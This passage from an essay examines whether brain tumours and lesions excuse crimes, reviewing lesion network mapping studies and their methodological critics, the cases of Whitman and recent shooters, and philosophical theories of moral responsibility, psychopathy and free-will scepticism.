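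The largest study, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026), collected published reports of 61 patients who had become aggressive, angry, agitated or irritable after a lesion, and compared their lesions with 716 that had caused other symptoms. The 61 lesions fell into two clusters according to the brain regions they were linked to. In one cluster, of 14 lesions, the links were mainly to the anterior cingulate cortex and other regions involved in motivation. In the other, of 47, they were mainly to the temporal lobes and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies near the midline at the base of the frontal lobe. The researchers associate this second network with disinhibition. The second cluster included 25 of the 30 patients who had committed crimes.

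That concentration is less striking than it sounds, because the second, larger cluster contained 77% of all the patients, so about 23 of the 30 offenders would be expected in it by chance. Crimes were recorded for 53% of the patients in the large cluster and 36% in the small one. By a simple chi-squared test, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in four in groups this small, even if there were no real difference. Miller and colleagues point out that the large cluster's network closely resembles Darby's, but 29 of their 61 patients had already been in Darby's study, so the two findings rest partly on the same evidence. A better check was their comparison with an aggression network from a separate group of 182 people with head injuries. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none, the small cluster scored 0.55 and the large one, with most of the offenders, only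 0.16.

### A dispute about the method

Three weeks before Miller's paper came out, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the method has a fundamental flaw. They had noticed that its published maps for addiction, migraine, vertigo and schizophrenia looked much the same.

Their explanation is mathematical. Suppose all the links in the average healthy brain are in one big table, *C*, with a row for each region. The row shows how strongly that region works with every other. A second table, *M*, records which regions each patient's lesion covers. Looking up a lesion's map then just means picking out its row of *C*, and combining the patients means adding the rows up:

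network map = sum over patients of (*M* × *C*)

Every study uses more or less the same *C*, the matrix of links between regions of a healthy brain. If the lesions are well scattered, the sum of even 20 or 25 rows is quite like the sum of all the rows, which shows only which regions have the most links. The patients' symptoms therefore hardly affect the result. When van den Heuvel and colleagues moved one set of lesions to random places 1,000 times, nearly all the resulting maps closely resembled the original. They also found a significant trace of this general pattern in 78 of the 102 published networks they re-analysed.

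Van den Heuvel and colleagues don't single out the work on crime, but some of it looks vulnerable to their criticism. The regions that kept turning up in their survey, which were the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal lobe, are prominent in Miller's smaller cluster. The larger cluster looks different, but van den Heuvel and colleagues also showed that when lesions lie close together, the method simply returns the ordinary network of that part of the brain. Miller's team sorted lesions by the similarity of their maps, and most of the lesions were in the frontal and temporal lobes, so a frontal and temporal network may be what any such collection would produce.

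Defenders of the method say that they knew about the problem and that the fourth step deals with it. Boes told The Transmitter (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*) that well-matched comparison groups share the general pattern and differ only in what matters for the symptom. He also recommends testing whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Shan Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their own data with the help of statisticians and concluded that their maps were specific to particular conditions. Van den Heuvel was not persuaded, since his team regards the comparison step as largely a repeat of the step before it. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who has not used the method, takes a position between the two sides and thinks the critics did not rule out that the maps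 contain some specific information.

Miller and colleagues did carry out the fourth step, so their results are better supported than Scarpazza's. It would still be rash to tell a court that a defendant's lesion lies in "the crime network". A more basic difficulty would remain even if all these maps were correct.

### The people nobody counted

All the studies draw on patients whose doctors chose to write about them. Doctors write up a man who assaults a child after developing a tumour, but have no reason to write up one with a similar tumour who goes on teaching. Miller and colleagues included 11 patients because they had committed crimes such as murder or aggravated assault, although the reports did not describe their behaviour. For those 11, the crime is the only evidence that the lesion had made them aggressive.

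The same thing can happen in careful reviews. In *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues (2019) gathered 85 cases of people who became persistently antisocial after a brain injury. They meant to include only cases in which they could infer a causal link, mainly because the person had been normal before and the change followed the injury. They also excluded lesions confined to the deep parts of the brain. Yet their table includes Charles Whitman as a case of damage to the right hemisphere.

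De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues were surprised by how few well-documented cases they found in such a long medical record. They also mention patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes who did not become antisocial, and a few who seem to have benefited from their injuries. Daniel Tranel, a neurology researcher, told CBS News that he had known people with brain tumours to lie, damage property and, extremely rarely, commit murder, but he thought a tumour would only very rarely make someone violent on its own. The neurosurgeon Patrick Kelly had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic, but had never seen one make anyone a paedophile.

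To find out how dangerous a lesion is, researchers would have to follow everyone who has it, including those who never hurt anyone, and compare them with similar people who do not have it. None of the mapping studies does this. Miller's 53% is the share of offenders among patients who entered the collection because they were aggressive, so it does not measure the risk that someone with such a lesion will commit a crime.

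### Two recent shooters

The missing count also limits what anyone can conclude about two American gunmen whose brains were examined after their deaths.

In July 2025 Shane Tamura, 27, killed four people and then himself in the Manhattan tower that houses the headquarters of the National Football League. He had played football at school, though never professionally. In a note he blamed chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a degenerative brain disease that can follow repeated blows to the head, and asked for someone to study his brain. That September, New York City's medical examiner announced that he had low-stage CTE. The office added that scientists were still studying how the disease affects people physically and mentally, and did not say that it had caused the shooting.

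Tamura had guessed correctly, as Whitman had when he asked for an autopsy. He could easily have been wrong, because head injuries often do not lead to CTE. Matschke describes a study of 47 donated brains from people with various histories of head trauma, in which only seven definitely had the disease and at least four people with heavy repeated exposure did not. But someone can be right about having a disease and wrong about how it has affected them. Doctors can diagnose CTE with certainty only after death, so nobody knows how many living former players have it at a low stage and lead ordinary lives.

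Robert Card, a 40-year-old Army reservist, killed 18 people in Lewiston, Maine, in October 2023 and then shot himself. He had been an instructor on a hand-grenade range, where he was probably exposed to thousands of small blasts, and in his last months he became paranoid and heard voices. Ann McKee and her colleagues at Boston University examined his brain and found marked damage to the white matter, with loss of nerve fibres, inflammation and injury to small blood vessels, but no chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE). McKee said she could not be certain that this damage caused the changes in his behaviour, but that brain injury had probably played a role in his symptoms.

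McKee's conclusion goes further than the medical examiner's, but it is about Card's symptoms. Most people who are paranoid or hear voices never shoot anybody, so explaining the symptoms does not by itself explain the killings. Neither man could be treated and then observed, as the Virginia teacher was.

### How a rare effect can be a probable cause

A tumour may explain a person's crime even if nearly everyone with such a tumour is harmless. The probability that a person with the tumour will offend is different from the probability that, once such a person has offended, the tumour made the difference. People often confuse the two when they object that a tumour cannot explain a crime because most people who have one never offend.

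A brain tumour could cause most of the serious assaults committed by people who have it, even if very few of them commit one. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 10 out of every million people without the tumour commit a serious assault each year, and that the tumour multiplies this risk by 10. Among a million people with the tumour, 100 would then commit a serious assault in a year. Ten of them would have done so without the tumour, and the other 90 would not. The remaining 999,900 people with the tumour would commit no serious assault that year.

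The number by which the tumour multiplies the risk is the relative risk, *RR*, and the proportion of cases due to it is the attributable share:

attributable share = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*

If the tumour multiplies the risk by only 1.5, the result is very different.

| Invented figures, per million people per year | Relative risk 10 | Relative risk 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders among people without the tumour | 10 | 10 |
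| Offenders among people with the tumour | 100 | 15 |
| Extra offenders due to the tumour | 90 | 5 |
| Attributable share | 90% | 33% |
| People with the tumour who do not offend | 999,900 | 999,985 |

In both columns, almost nobody with the tumour offends. In the first, the tumour is very probably a cause of any given offender's crime, but in the second, two out of three offenders with the tumour would have committed their crimes with healthy brains. When the relative risk is above 2, an offender with the tumour probably would not have committed the crime without it.

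The calculation is reliable only if people with and without the tumour are otherwise alike. It also leaves out cases where someone would have offended anyway and the tumour only made the crime happen sooner or made it worse, so the attributable share can understate how often a tumour contributed. The share is an average, and evidence about a particular person should change the probability that the tumour caused their crime. The Virginia teacher's remissions and relapse raise that probability considerably, while Whitman's threat against another Marine three years before the killings lowers it.

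For real tumours and low-stage CTE, the main obstacle is that nobody knows the relative risk. Published cases show that it is above 1 for some lesions in some people, since the Virginia case is hard to explain otherwise, but they cannot show whether a typical orbitofrontal tumour belongs in the first column or the second. Unless there is evidence such as a remission, an expert who testifies that a tumour "probably" caused a crime is therefore relying on a relative risk that nobody has measured.

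Suppose researchers did measure it, and a defendant was one of the 90. He would not have committed the crime without the tumour. But many offenders would not have committed theirs without six pints of beer, an insult, or a friend who lent them a gun, and people do not usually think that this alone excuses them. As with Whitman, we would still need to know what the tumour did to his self-control. Swerdlow said of the schoolteacher that "he knew what he was doing was wrong". He also said that the man didn't think there was anything the matter with him, and didn't stop. The two operations are good evidence that the tumour caused the schoolteacher's urges, but they don't show how hard it would have been for him to resist them.

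## What must an illness take away before blame is out of place?

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters how hard it would have been for the Virginia schoolteacher to resist his urges. Some hold that a person is accountable for an act only if he had certain abilities when he did it, so an illness excuses him by damaging those abilities. Others care more about what the act shows about him, such as contempt for the victim or a value he lives by. On their view, an illness excuses him if it breaks the link between the act and his own attitudes.

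We can compare these accounts by applying them to the schoolteacher, to Reed in the delusion version of the shooting, where he believes he is defending himself, and to Whitman. Whitman's case needs two readings because the evidence is so thin. On the reading most favourable to him, the tumour gave him violent urges that he fought for months, and it weakened his understanding of what killing people meant. On the least favourable reading, the tumour made no difference, and he was an angry, unhappy man who planned the killings and carried them out. Nearly everyone would hold him fully to blame on the second reading, so the disagreements concern the first.

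### Recognising reasons and acting on them

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the best-known account based on abilities in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that people are accountable for an act if reasons could have influenced the process that led to it. This reasons-responsiveness consists of receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. An illness can damage either without the other. Reed cannot recognise that Cole is harmless, though he would lower the gun if he did. The schoolteacher recognised the reasons to leave his stepdaughter alone but did not act on them.

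To judge whether someone could have responded to a reason, Fischer and Ravizza imagine him deciding by the same process but facing different reasons. For example, would a thief have put the watch back if he had noticed a guard? Brink (2013), in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, distinguishes grades of responsiveness. A strongly responsive person recognises and acts on a sufficient reason whenever there is one. Requiring this would excuse every wrongdoer, because none would meet the standard. A weakly responsive person would recognise and act on a sufficient reason in at least one situation, however extreme, and Brink thinks this is too little to require. He imagines a woman with agoraphobia who would leave her house only to escape imminent death. It would be harsh to blame her for staying indoors when going out was the only way to prevent a minor property crime. Brink therefore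 requires moderate responsiveness, which means regularly recognising sufficient reasons and regularly acting on them, and he deliberately leaves "regularly" vague.

Fischer and Ravizza also require regular receptivity, but they think weak reactivity is enough. In their view, someone who can act on one good reason to do otherwise has the general ability to act on others. The schoolteacher presumably would not have approached his stepdaughter with a policeman in the room, so on their account he could react to reasons and was probably accountable. Brink would ask how he responded to more ordinary deterrents. He responded poorly, since even the prospect of prison did not stop him.

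The legal scholar Stephen Morse doubts that urges excuse anyone in this way. He points out that an addict could resist the drug if somebody held a gun to his head, and he thinks we cannot tell whether a person could not resist an urge or simply did not. Brink replies that the agoraphobic woman shows how someone might respond to a threat of death and to almost nothing else. He also thinks that telling "can't" from "won't" is no harder than telling people who could not see that an act was wrong from people who did not try to, which we already have to do. A long, consistent history of failing to do what one judges best is evidence of "can't". The schoolteacher's failures began around the time the tumour grew and stopped after the operation. This is better evidence than courts or philosophers usually have, although it does not show whether his urges became stronger or his control became weaker.

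Brink borrows a distinction from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A person conquers an urge by resisting it, and circumvents it by making it difficult to act on, as an alcoholic does when he pours away his whisky. An urge is irresistible only if the person can do neither. The schoolteacher might have moved out of the house, but only if he had seen that something was wrong with him, and Swerdlow said that he didn't. Whitman did see that something was wrong with him, and even if he could not conquer his urges, he had four months in which to get rid of his rifles or go back to Heatly. This seriously weakens the favourable reading of his case.

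Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process leading to an act be the agent's own, a condition that might help excuse both men. The process becomes his own as he learns to see himself as a fair target of praise and blame for its results. A tumour changes how a person makes decisions without his consent. The schoolteacher had spent four decades taking responsibility for the way he made decisions before the tumour, and one could argue that he never took responsibility for the way he made them afterwards.

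### A fair opportunity

Brink and Nelkin argue in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013) that these abilities matter because it is fair to blame someone for wrongdoing only if he had a fair opportunity to avoid it. That opportunity requires both normative competence and situational control. Normative competence is the ability to recognise that an act is wrong and to govern oneself accordingly. A person loses situational control if, for example, a gang threatens to hurt his daughter unless he drives the getaway car. Wallace had argued similarly in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) that it is unfair to hold people to moral demands unless they have the power to grasp moral reasons and to control their conduct by them. On both accounts, a man who could have seen that he was doing wrong but didn't bother has no excuse, because he had the power to do so.

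Brink and Nelkin's account also covers the tumour version of Reed's case, which fitted neither of Strawson's kinds of plea. They treat an exemption as a kind of excuse, one that affects much of a person's conduct for a long time, as childhood does. Obstacles to blame vary in how much conduct they affect, how long they last and whether they lie inside the person or in the situation. Kleptomania may last a lifetime but affect only stealing, while dementia from dehydration affects all of a person's conduct for a day. Reed's tumour lies inside him, affects mainly his anger and lasts until a surgeon removes it, so Brink and Nelkin can describe his case without classing him with either infants or people who slip.

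On this account the schoolteacher has at least a partial excuse. Brink counts damage to the prefrontal cortex in adulthood as a loss of the ability to govern oneself. He cites Phineas Gage, a railway worker who reportedly could no longer stick to his own judgements after an explosion drove an iron bar through his skull, though Sinnott-Armstrong argues in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that Gage was less abnormal than people claim. Reed, who was deluded, has a full excuse because he had no fair chance to find out that the man he was attacking was harmless. Whitman, on the favourable reading, has a substantial excuse, but the months in which he might have found a way around his urges count against a complete one.

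Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink and Nelkin's account cannot explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters morally. Suppose Whitman's letter was sincere and he believed he was sparing Kathy by killing her, but he could have seen through this idea if he had thought harder. On Brink and Nelkin's account, he has no excuse, because he had the ability to see that he was wrong and didn't use it. If Husak is right, the sincere belief should itself reduce the blame somewhat. Most people would probably hesitate to blame Whitman as much as a man who stabbed his wife knowing it was murder, which favours Husak's view.

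### Ill will

Strawson observed that people resent malice but not accidents. This suggests a simpler test for blame, which is whether the act showed ill will or disregard for the victim. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert have each defended accounts of this sort, on which a person can be to blame for contempt he could not help having.

Deluded Reed is not to blame by this test, because he meant to save his own life from a murderer, which shows no ill will towards an innocent neighbour. But the result depends on what the delusion is about. Suppose Reed instead falsely believes that Cole has been mocking him on the radio, and shoots him in revenge. Killing a man for mockery would be murder even if the mockery were real, so in this case Reed did show ill will and may be to blame. Brink and Nelkin would still ask whether the psychosis had damaged his ability to see that mockery is no reason to kill,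 or his ability to stop himself.

On the quality-of-will approach, the tumour can reduce the schoolteacher's blame without any appeal to what he was able to do. He knew that his advances were wrong and made them anyway, which suggests disregard for a child. But how strongly an act indicates a lack of concern for others depends on what that concern had to overcome. If a man drops a friend's vase because someone tickled him, we do not conclude that he cares little about the vase, though we might if he dropped it to answer the telephone. Similarly, acting on an abnormally strong urge is weaker evidence of indifference than acting on an ordinary one.

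This test gives different results for Whitman's killing of Kathy and his killing of strangers. In his letter he wrote of his love for Kathy, and on the favourable reading his thinking was so distorted that he killed her without ill will. But he never claimed to be doing the strangers a kindness, and he showed a very clear disregard for human life by shooting at them for more than an hour and a half. Anyone who excuses him for those deaths has to hold either that the disregard was not really his or that a person needs more than disregard to deserve blame.

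Brink and Nelkin describe a man whose actions show malice but who had no real opportunity to do otherwise, perhaps because a serious mental illness left him unable to make competent decisions. They think that hard feelings towards him may still be appropriate, but that resentment and indignation are not.

### Whose desire was it?

The other possibility, that the disregard was not Whitman's own, draws on theories of self-expression. Harry Frankfurt observed in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish that the craving would not move him. On Frankfurt's early account, a person acts as his true self when he acts on a desire that he wants to act on. Watson looked to values instead, holding that a person is responsible for what he does when it reflects what he thinks worth doing. The appeal of these theories is clearest with kleptomania. As Faraci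 and Shoemaker put the idea in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), the desire that moves the kleptomaniac is not hers in the important sense, because she is alienated from it.

Whitman's letters seem to describe this kind of alienation from his violent thoughts. But he also presented killing Kathy as a considered decision. By Frankfurt's test or Watson's, a killer who has thought the killing over and approves of it is acting as himself. Alienation, which would count in Whitman's favour, therefore fits his urges that spring better than his decision on 31 July.

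It is hard to know whether to judge the schoolteacher's urges by his values with the tumour or without it. The urges were foreign to the man he was without the tumour. But while he had it, he did not think anything was wrong with him, so he may not have been alienated from them. If a tumour gives someone a desire and also makes him content with it, the desire counts as his own on any test that considers only his attitudes at the time. A defender of self-expression could consider his whole life instead. That works well for a man who recovers, but it is less clear how to apply it to a patient with dementia, whose old values will never return.

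Deluded Reed poses a different problem. He wants to defend himself, approves of wanting to, and values his life, so the shooting does express his deeper self, in particular his willingness to kill in self-defence. A theory that holds him responsible for whatever his deeper self produces would need to explain why he is not responsible for murder.

Wolf's objection that a bad childhood may have made someone's real self what it is is best known from her example of JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo spends his boyhood at his father's side, absorbs his values and grows up to send people to torture chambers on a whim. On reflection, he wants to be this sort of person. Wolf doubts that he is responsible. She concludes that responsibility takes more than self-expression and adds a requirement of sanity, by which she means the ability to recognise and appreciate the world for what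 it is, including the difference between right and wrong. *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse* counts JoJo among the people whom standard real-self theories wrongly hold responsible, and argues that these theories also wrongly clear others.

Faraci and Shoemaker tested whether people share Wolf's reaction to JoJo. They asked students to rate a dictator's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. A dictator with no stated background averaged 5.8, and one brought up as JoJo was, in a country cut off from the world, averaged 4.77. On average, students blamed the second dictator less, but they still blamed him. Wolf could still be right about JoJo, but she cannot assume that everyone will find her view obvious.

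Wolf's sanity condition excuses Reed, because his delusions kept him from seeing the world as it was. It could also excuse Whitman on the favourable reading of his case, if he had lost the ability to appreciate what he was doing. The schoolteacher knew right from wrong, so the condition does not excuse him. On Wolf's view, his excuse would have to come from a failure to govern his actions by his deeper self.

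| Account | The schoolteacher | Reed with the delusion | Whitman, read favourably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons-responsiveness (Fischer and Ravizza) | Probably accountable, unless the process was not his own | Excused | Accountable, unless he could no longer recognise moral reasons |
| Fair opportunity (Brink and Nelkin); moral powers (Wallace) | At least partly excused | Excused | Largely excused, but not completely |
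| Quality of will | To blame, but less so if the urge was abnormally strong | Excused, unless he shot in revenge | To blame for the strangers, less clearly for his wife and mother |
| Self-expression (Frankfurt, early Watson) | Depends on whether his old or his altered self counts | The act is his own, but as self-defence | Excused for urges he rejected, not for a decision he endorsed |
| Self-expression plus sanity (Wolf) | As above, since he knew right from wrong | Excused | Excused if he could not appreciate what he was doing |

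### Psychopaths and moral understanding

The table doesn't settle how much moral understanding blame requires. This matters for Whitman, who knew that other people would try to stop him but may not have grasped why the killings were so terrible. Philosophers usually discuss the question using the example of psychopathy. Psychopaths feel little empathy, guilt or remorse, and they often lie, manipulate and act on impulse. Psychologists measure the condition with Robert Hare's checklist of 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2, and the usual threshold is about 30 out of 40. Psychopathy usually begins in childhood, unlike the schoolteacher's urges.

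Psychopaths make a good test because they can reason and can state the moral rules as well as anyone. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that they still fail to appreciate those rules and are therefore not accountable. He proposes that appreciation requires implicit moral attitudes, which are automatic reactions against wrongdoing that work like unconscious racial bias. He and his colleagues used a priming task to look for these attitudes in prisoners. If a person has them, a word such as "murder" should automatically push that person towards a negative response to whatever comes next. Prisoners who scored low on psychopathy showed this effect. In high scorers it was much weaker or missing, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. The responses took less than a second, so the prisoners could hardly have faked them.

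Earlier tests were easier to fool. James Blair asked prisoners whether various acts would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them, to separate moral rules from conventions. Psychopaths tended to answer that everything would still be wrong, perhaps to look reformed. Eyal Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that incentive by telling prisoners that exactly half the acts on their list were wrong whatever the rules were. Psychopathy then made no difference to how well the prisoners sorted the acts. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the prisoners now had to predict what most people would think, which an anthropologist can do for a society whose morality he does not share. The priming task avoids this objection because it does not ask for anyone's opinion.

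The priming result does not show a lack of appreciation. A nurse with years in an emergency ward may no longer flinch at wounds, but she still understands that they are bad. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, scanned 88 imprisoned men during a task that did not ask for moral judgements. Those who scored high for psychopathy had less activity in two brain regions when they watched people being harmed rather than helped. This too shows that psychopaths process harm differently, but not that they are unable to understand that it is bad. The wider evidence for such an inability is weaker still. Larsen cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 23 studies and 4,376 people, which found some subtle differences in psychopaths' moral judgement but none robust enough to support the popular belief that they lack it.

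Brink doubts that appreciation is necessary. By analogy, a person might recognise a fine wine without having tasted it, but could appreciate it only by tasting it or knowing what made it fine. Brink thinks that a fair opportunity to avoid serious wrongdoing requires only recognition, and perhaps a rough ability to rank wrongs by gravity, because basic morality is not subtle. On this view, a man who knows that murder is forbidden and much worse than theft knows enough to refrain from killing.

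Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, argues that a psychopath can deserve blame even if he is incapable of moral understanding. When a psychopath knowingly hurts someone for money, he judges that the victim's pain is no reason to stop. Talbert thinks this judgement is contemptuous and the victim can reasonably resent it. He is replying to Dana Nelkin, who distinguishes lacking respect for people from disrespecting them. She uses Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature that eats whatever tastes good. It takes no account of its victims, but nobody would call it malicious. Nelkin thinks a psychopath who cannot see that other people's interests matter is in a similar position. Talbert answers that psychopaths are other people's colleagues and relatives, weigh reasons as others do, and can deliberately set themselves against someone.

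Talbert's best argument compares two people who injure you to get what they want, without considering whether it is justified. One could have seen that it was wrong, and the other is a psychopath who could not. He asks why an unused ability should make it fitting to resent only one of them. Nelkin holds that the competent wrongdoer is indifferent to moral claims in a way the psychopath can't be. But a person who never noticed the claims wasn't indifferent to them in that way either, so by the same reasoning many ordinary wrongdoers too may not be blameworthy.

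Levy argues that psychopaths deserve much less blame even on quality-of-will accounts. He thinks that they have trouble imagining themselves in the past and future, and that somebody with this difficulty cannot grasp what is valuable about being a person. A psychopath can intend to hurt someone, but he cannot intend the special kind of harm that only a person can suffer. His act therefore expresses something closer to what other people express when they hurt an animal.

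Talbert shows that some hostile emotion fits the psychopath, but not that it would be fair to make him suffer for a failure he could not avoid. The argument matters less for the schoolteacher, who had the moral understanding that psychopaths may lack. Even if Whitman's tumour had slightly dulled his empathy, as Koenigs thought possible, he was far from psychopathy, and a loss of understanding would have to be much greater to excuse him.

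### Partial excuses

Most of the disputed verdicts in the table concern people who had some of the relevant ability and not all of it. Brink thinks that responsibility comes in degrees because the underlying abilities do, and he writes what a wrongdoer deserves as a product:

desert = wrongdoing × responsibility

Suppose we rate wrongdoing from 0 to 100 and responsibility from 0 to 1, and multiply the two to get blame. With invented figures, a murder rated 100 by a man whose responsibility is 0.3 scores 30, while a theft rated 5 by a fully responsible thief scores 5. Nobody can really measure these things, but the example illustrates how an illness may excuse most of an atrocious act and still leave the person who did it more to blame than a healthy person who did something petty. Saying that Whitman's tumour "partly excused" him would therefore not imply that he was nearly innocent.

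An impairment also excuses less when the reasons to act otherwise are stronger. We may forgive the agoraphobic woman for not going out to stop a petty theft, but we would expect much more effort from her if a child were drowning across the road. The reasons against murder are about as strong as reasons can be, so a tumour that would excuse Whitman for shouting at a waiter might still leave him largely to blame for a killing, provided he could respond to reasons that strong. His responsibility could also have varied over the two days, since he may have been less able to think clearly when he killed his mother and Kathy than when he went shopping for guns the next morning.

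Criminal law mostly treats a defendant as fully responsible if he is above a cut-off, but private moral judgement does not need one. We can blame the schoolteacher less than a healthy offender without deciding whether he is above a cut-off.

### Ignoring the warning signs

Tracing could make Reed answerable for a seizure he had risked by throwing away his tablets, and it can apply to mental illness too. Brink imagines a woman whose mental disorder is controlled by medication. While she is well, she chooses to stop taking it, and later does something wrong when she is too ill to know better. Brink thinks her illness should not excuse her, and he offers two explanations. On the tracing view, her earlier responsibility carries forward to the later act. Brink prefers the other explanation, that she was not responsible when she acted, but the act was a reasonably foreseeable result of a decision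 she was responsible for.

Brain tumours rarely involve such a clear decision, because patients do not know that they have a tumour. Suppose that Reed, in the tumour version, had suffered headaches and rages for three months before he shot Cole. He had broken a door, and his wife had begged him to see a doctor. He made an appointment but cancelled it, and he still kept a loaded gun in the hall. Even without knowing about the tumour, he would be at fault if he knew that his temper had changed, that he might hurt somebody, and that he could reduce the danger by seeing the doctor or locking the gun away. It would be much harder to blame him if he put everything down to poor sleep and had some reason to.

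Talbert describes a dispute that bears on whether Reed is to blame if he should have realised the danger but didn't. Gideon Rosen holds that people who do not know they are doing wrong are to blame only if their ignorance results from an earlier occasion when they knowingly did wrong. He thinks we rarely have good grounds for believing that it does. William FitzPatrick thinks it is enough that they could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct their ignorance. On Rosen's view, Reed escapes blame unless he cancelled the appointment knowing that he ought to keep it. On FitzPatrick's view, Reed might be culpable because of his wife's fear and the broken door.

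FitzPatrick's standard needs care when an illness affects the patient's judgement of himself. It would be unfair to expect the schoolteacher to notice a change that the tumour kept him from recognising. Other people told him that his behaviour had to stop, but they treated it as a sexual addiction, and by then he may already have lost much of his ability to stop. Tracing works only if there was a time when the person understood the danger and could still do something about it. Murphy and Washington add that medicine has no easy or certain way to prevent severe psychosis, so for many deluded people there may be no earlier mistake to blame them for.

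Whitman did have such a time. Murphy and Washington mention the sociologists' idea of the "sick role", which releases people from some of their duties but may require them to try to get well. Whitman told Heatly about the danger in March and did not go back. If the tumour later took away his control, he would be to blame for neglecting a danger he knew about. That is a grave fault when other people's lives are at risk, but a lesser one than murder.

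## If every act has causes in the brain, why should a tumour excuse?

Suppose doctors could have shown that Whitman would never have climbed the tower without his tumour. Many people would then stop blaming him. Some scientists and philosophers would also excuse him, but for a reason that would excuse every other killer too. Their argument has four steps.

1. If the tumour made Whitman kill, he does not deserve blame, because he did nothing to bring the tumour about.
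2. Every act comes from states of the agent's brain, and those states trace back in the end to genes, upbringing and other things that the agent did nothing to bring about.
3. So every wrongdoer is in Whitman's position in the respect that clears him.
4. So nobody deserves blame for anything.

Few neuroscientists would dispute the second step, so anyone who wants to excuse Whitman without excusing everyone has to find a fault in the first or the third.

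### Those who accept the conclusion

Sam Harris, a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, defended this argument in his book *Free Will* (2012). He regards a tumour as only an unusually obvious example of how physical events produce thoughts and actions in every brain. He thinks a full understanding of a healthy killer's brain should excuse him as much as finding a tumour in it would. The neuroscientist David Eagleman holds that people at a fork in the road do not really choose which way to go. *Mechanical Choices* quotes his conclusion: "Criminals should always be treated as incapable of having acted otherwise."

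Robert Sapolsky, a neurobiologist at Stanford, has given two different reasons for excusing someone with terrible brain damage. *The Brain on the Stand* (Rosen, 2007) reports his view that such a person may know right from wrong and still be unable to control himself. Sapolsky compares him to a car whose brakes have failed, and thinks that ideas like punishment and sin do not apply to him. Most people can control themselves, so this reason excuses only some. Sapolsky has also called for criminal justice with "no blame, only prior causes", a phrase that appears in *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*. That would excuse everyone, and the comparison with failed brakes does not support it.

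The psychologists Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, concede that the law can accommodate any discovery about the brain. Legal responsibility depends, roughly, on whether the defendant was rational, and learning what caused his behaviour doesn't make him less rational. But they doubt that rationality is what people really care about. They imagine Mr Puppet, a murderer whose genes and upbringing a scientist arranged so that he would become a criminal. He is as rational as most murderers, but they expect us to hesitate to blame him because forces beyond his control shaped him. Since genes and upbringing shaped everyone else too, they conclude that we should hesitate about everyone.

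*Greene and Cohen's incompatibilism*, a set of notes for a philosophy course at Pomona College, treats Mr Puppet as the critical part of the argument. According to the notes, a student noticed a weakness in it, because we can blame the scientist for Mr Puppet's crimes, but ordinary criminals have no scientist behind them.

Greene and Cohen also predicted that neuroscience would change people's minds by illustrating old arguments vividly. The evidence is mixed. *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes toward Young Offenders?* describes an experiment in which people recommended a sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. Those who had first read a short passage explaining behaviour by the brain and rejecting free will chose a sentence half as long, on average, as the others. A later series of similar studies found no effect on blame or punishment. In any case,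 a change in public opinion would not show that the new opinion was correct.

### Professor Plum

The philosopher Derk Pereboom makes a more careful argument in his book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, which Caruso (2014) summarises. Pereboom denies that anyone has what he calls basic desert, which means deserving blame simply for doing something one understood to be wrong, whatever good or harm the blaming does.

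In Pereboom's example, Professor Plum kills White for personal gain. Plum is often selfish but can generally govern himself by moral reasons. His desire to kill her is not irresistible, he wants to act on it, and he would have held back if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He therefore passes the tests for moral responsibility proposed by Frankfurt, by Fischer and Ravizza, and by Wallace. Pereboom keeps all this fixed and changes only how Plum came to reason as he does.

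1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about White. This makes his reasoning so selfish that he decides to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists programme Plum at the beginning of his life, so that when the time comes he reasons in exactly the same way.
3. Plum's community trains him to be selfish before he is old enough to resist.
4. Plum has a normal upbringing, in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including his decision.

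Pereboom expects us to clear Plum in the first case. He then asks what difference between one case and the next could make Plum blameworthy. He argues that the passage of time can't, because it doesn't matter whether Plum was programmed seconds or forty years before the murder. The scientists' involvement can't either, since we would still clear Plum if a machine formed by accident had done the same to his brain. This also answers the student's objection to Mr Puppet. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, Plum does not deserve blame in the fourth, where he is an ordinary murderer.

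Randomness in physics does not make Plum responsible. Most physicists think that quantum events involve chance, but if chance had left Plum's decision open, nothing about him would have settled which way it went. Pereboom thinks Plum would have no more control over such a decision than over one that earlier events had fixed.

Michael McKenna accepts that the four cases are alike, but argues that because it is not clear at the outset that the ordinary murderer is blameless, it is not clear that the man manipulated by the button-pressers is either. Pereboom replies that we should start with an open mind about the ordinary murderer and let the other cases influence us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) reports that many people find McKenna's kind of answer too hard to believe. Others look for a difference between the cases, but a critic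 can usually invent a new case without that difference.

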